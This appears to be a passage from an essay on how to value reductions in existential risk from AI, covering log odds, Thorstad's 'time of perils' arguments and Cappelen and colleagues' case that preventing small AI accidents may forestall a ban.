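Percentage points and bits rank the same achievements in opposite orders. For someone deciding whether to work on AI or on malaria, percentage points are the right measure, because they show how much more likely humanity is to survive. Bits are more useful for seeing how efforts combine. If ten groups each doubled the odds of survival, they would turn odds of 1 to 1,024 into an even chance, though the first group would have raised the chance by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

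For Yudkowsky, the value of a bit depends on the starting probability. He says he worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was roughly 50%, since the same effort changes the probability most in the middle of the range.

When every route is likely, blocking one matters only in the rare futures where the others are shut, so a specialist may be tempted to plan as if they were. Yudkowsky also warns against this, because people who do it seldom stop at one convenient assumption. After three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, they are planning for a world that has a 0.1% chance of existing. It's reasonable to count the value of blocking a route in such a world, but only after multiplying it by the world's probability.

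Yudkowsky called his approach "dying with dignity". Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the aim of raising the log odds for the sake of argument, but finds the phrase demotivating. The complaint is fair, because the proposal is partly meant to keep people working.

### Whether later dangers make survival worth less

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) argues that a high level of existential risk usually makes reducing that risk less valuable, not more, because people saved from one catastrophe will probably meet another.

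In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, taken from Ord, every century of human life has the same value $v$ and the same risk of extinction $r$. Surviving this century is then worth $v/r$, which is $5v$ if the risk is 20% and $50v$ if it is 2%. Halving the risk is worth $0.5v$ in both cases, because it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth $5v$ or 1 point to the chance of a future worth $50v$. But a reduction of one percentage point is worth ten times as much in the safer world.

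The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% a century while the danger lasts and 0.1% a century afterwards. Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but only 0.4 if it lasts twenty. He compares this to someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to give up a lot to survive. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and should enjoy the days they have.

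The value of blocking an AI route therefore depends on what comes after AI. With four independent routes, each carrying a 10% risk this century, blocking one is worth about 0.2 centuries if every later century is just as dangerous, and 73 centuries if the later risk is 0.1% per century. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, greater wealth or settling other planets will make humanity safe soon. But he sets aside the possibility that AI itself could make humanity safe, for example by putting civilisation under one power able to manage every risk. *Space settlement and the time of perils* calls this "a big asterisk" on his argument. The exception matters especially here, because several of the ways to survive advanced AI would also change how dangerous the following centuries are.

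Uncertainty about the future also helps the other side. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that anyone who finds a high and a low estimate of constant risk equally credible will value the future as if the risk were much closer to the low one. In Thorstad's simplest model, getting through this century is worth 5 centuries if the risk per century is 20% and 1,000 if it is 0.1%, so someone who finds both equally credible should value it at the average, about 500. A pessimist can avoid this result only by being very confident that the risk is high.

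Thorstad also accepts that some work might be justified by its benefits to people alive today. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, lowering its probability by 7.3 percentage points would save about 580 million of the world's 8 billion people on average, whatever happens in later centuries.

### Closures that backfire

All these figures assume that blocking one route leaves the others unchanged. When it doesn't, the gain can shrink or disappear. With four independent routes that each have a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, solving misalignment would leave the total risk unchanged if it raised the chance of catastrophe from misuse from 10% to 19%.

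In a more surprising case, described earlier, saving a small city from an AI accident also prevents a ban. Cappelen and colleagues call this the Crucial Scenario and use it to argue that much safety research has a hidden downside.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of such an accident if nobody prevents it. The chance of a ban is 30% after an accident and 5% otherwise, and without a ban there is a 40% chance of existential catastrophe later. Preventing the accident then raises the total risk by

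$$10\% \times (30\%-5\%) \times 40\% = 1 \text{ percentage point}$$

This assumes that people always survive the accident. If more than about 14% of such accidents would destroy humanity, preventing them lowers the total risk after all. Nobody can estimate these numbers well enough to justify letting an accident destroy a city, and Cappelen and colleagues don't argue for doing so.

Besides accident prevention, they recommend what they call *accident leveraging*, which aims to make an accident or near miss more likely to lead to a ban. If publicity about the prevented disaster raised the chance of a ban from 5% to 30%, the safety measure in the example would have no hidden downside. They also suggest blaming the whole industry for an accident, since people who blame a few bad actors may conclude that the technology is fine.

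Their suggestion about regulation is harder to accept. A government can require a licence before a company releases a model, or it can allow the release and make the company pay for any harm. Cappelen and colleagues say that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer the second system because it prevents fewer accidents. But a company can't fully pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so liability does least to prevent the worst accidents, including any that would leave nobody alive to learn from them.
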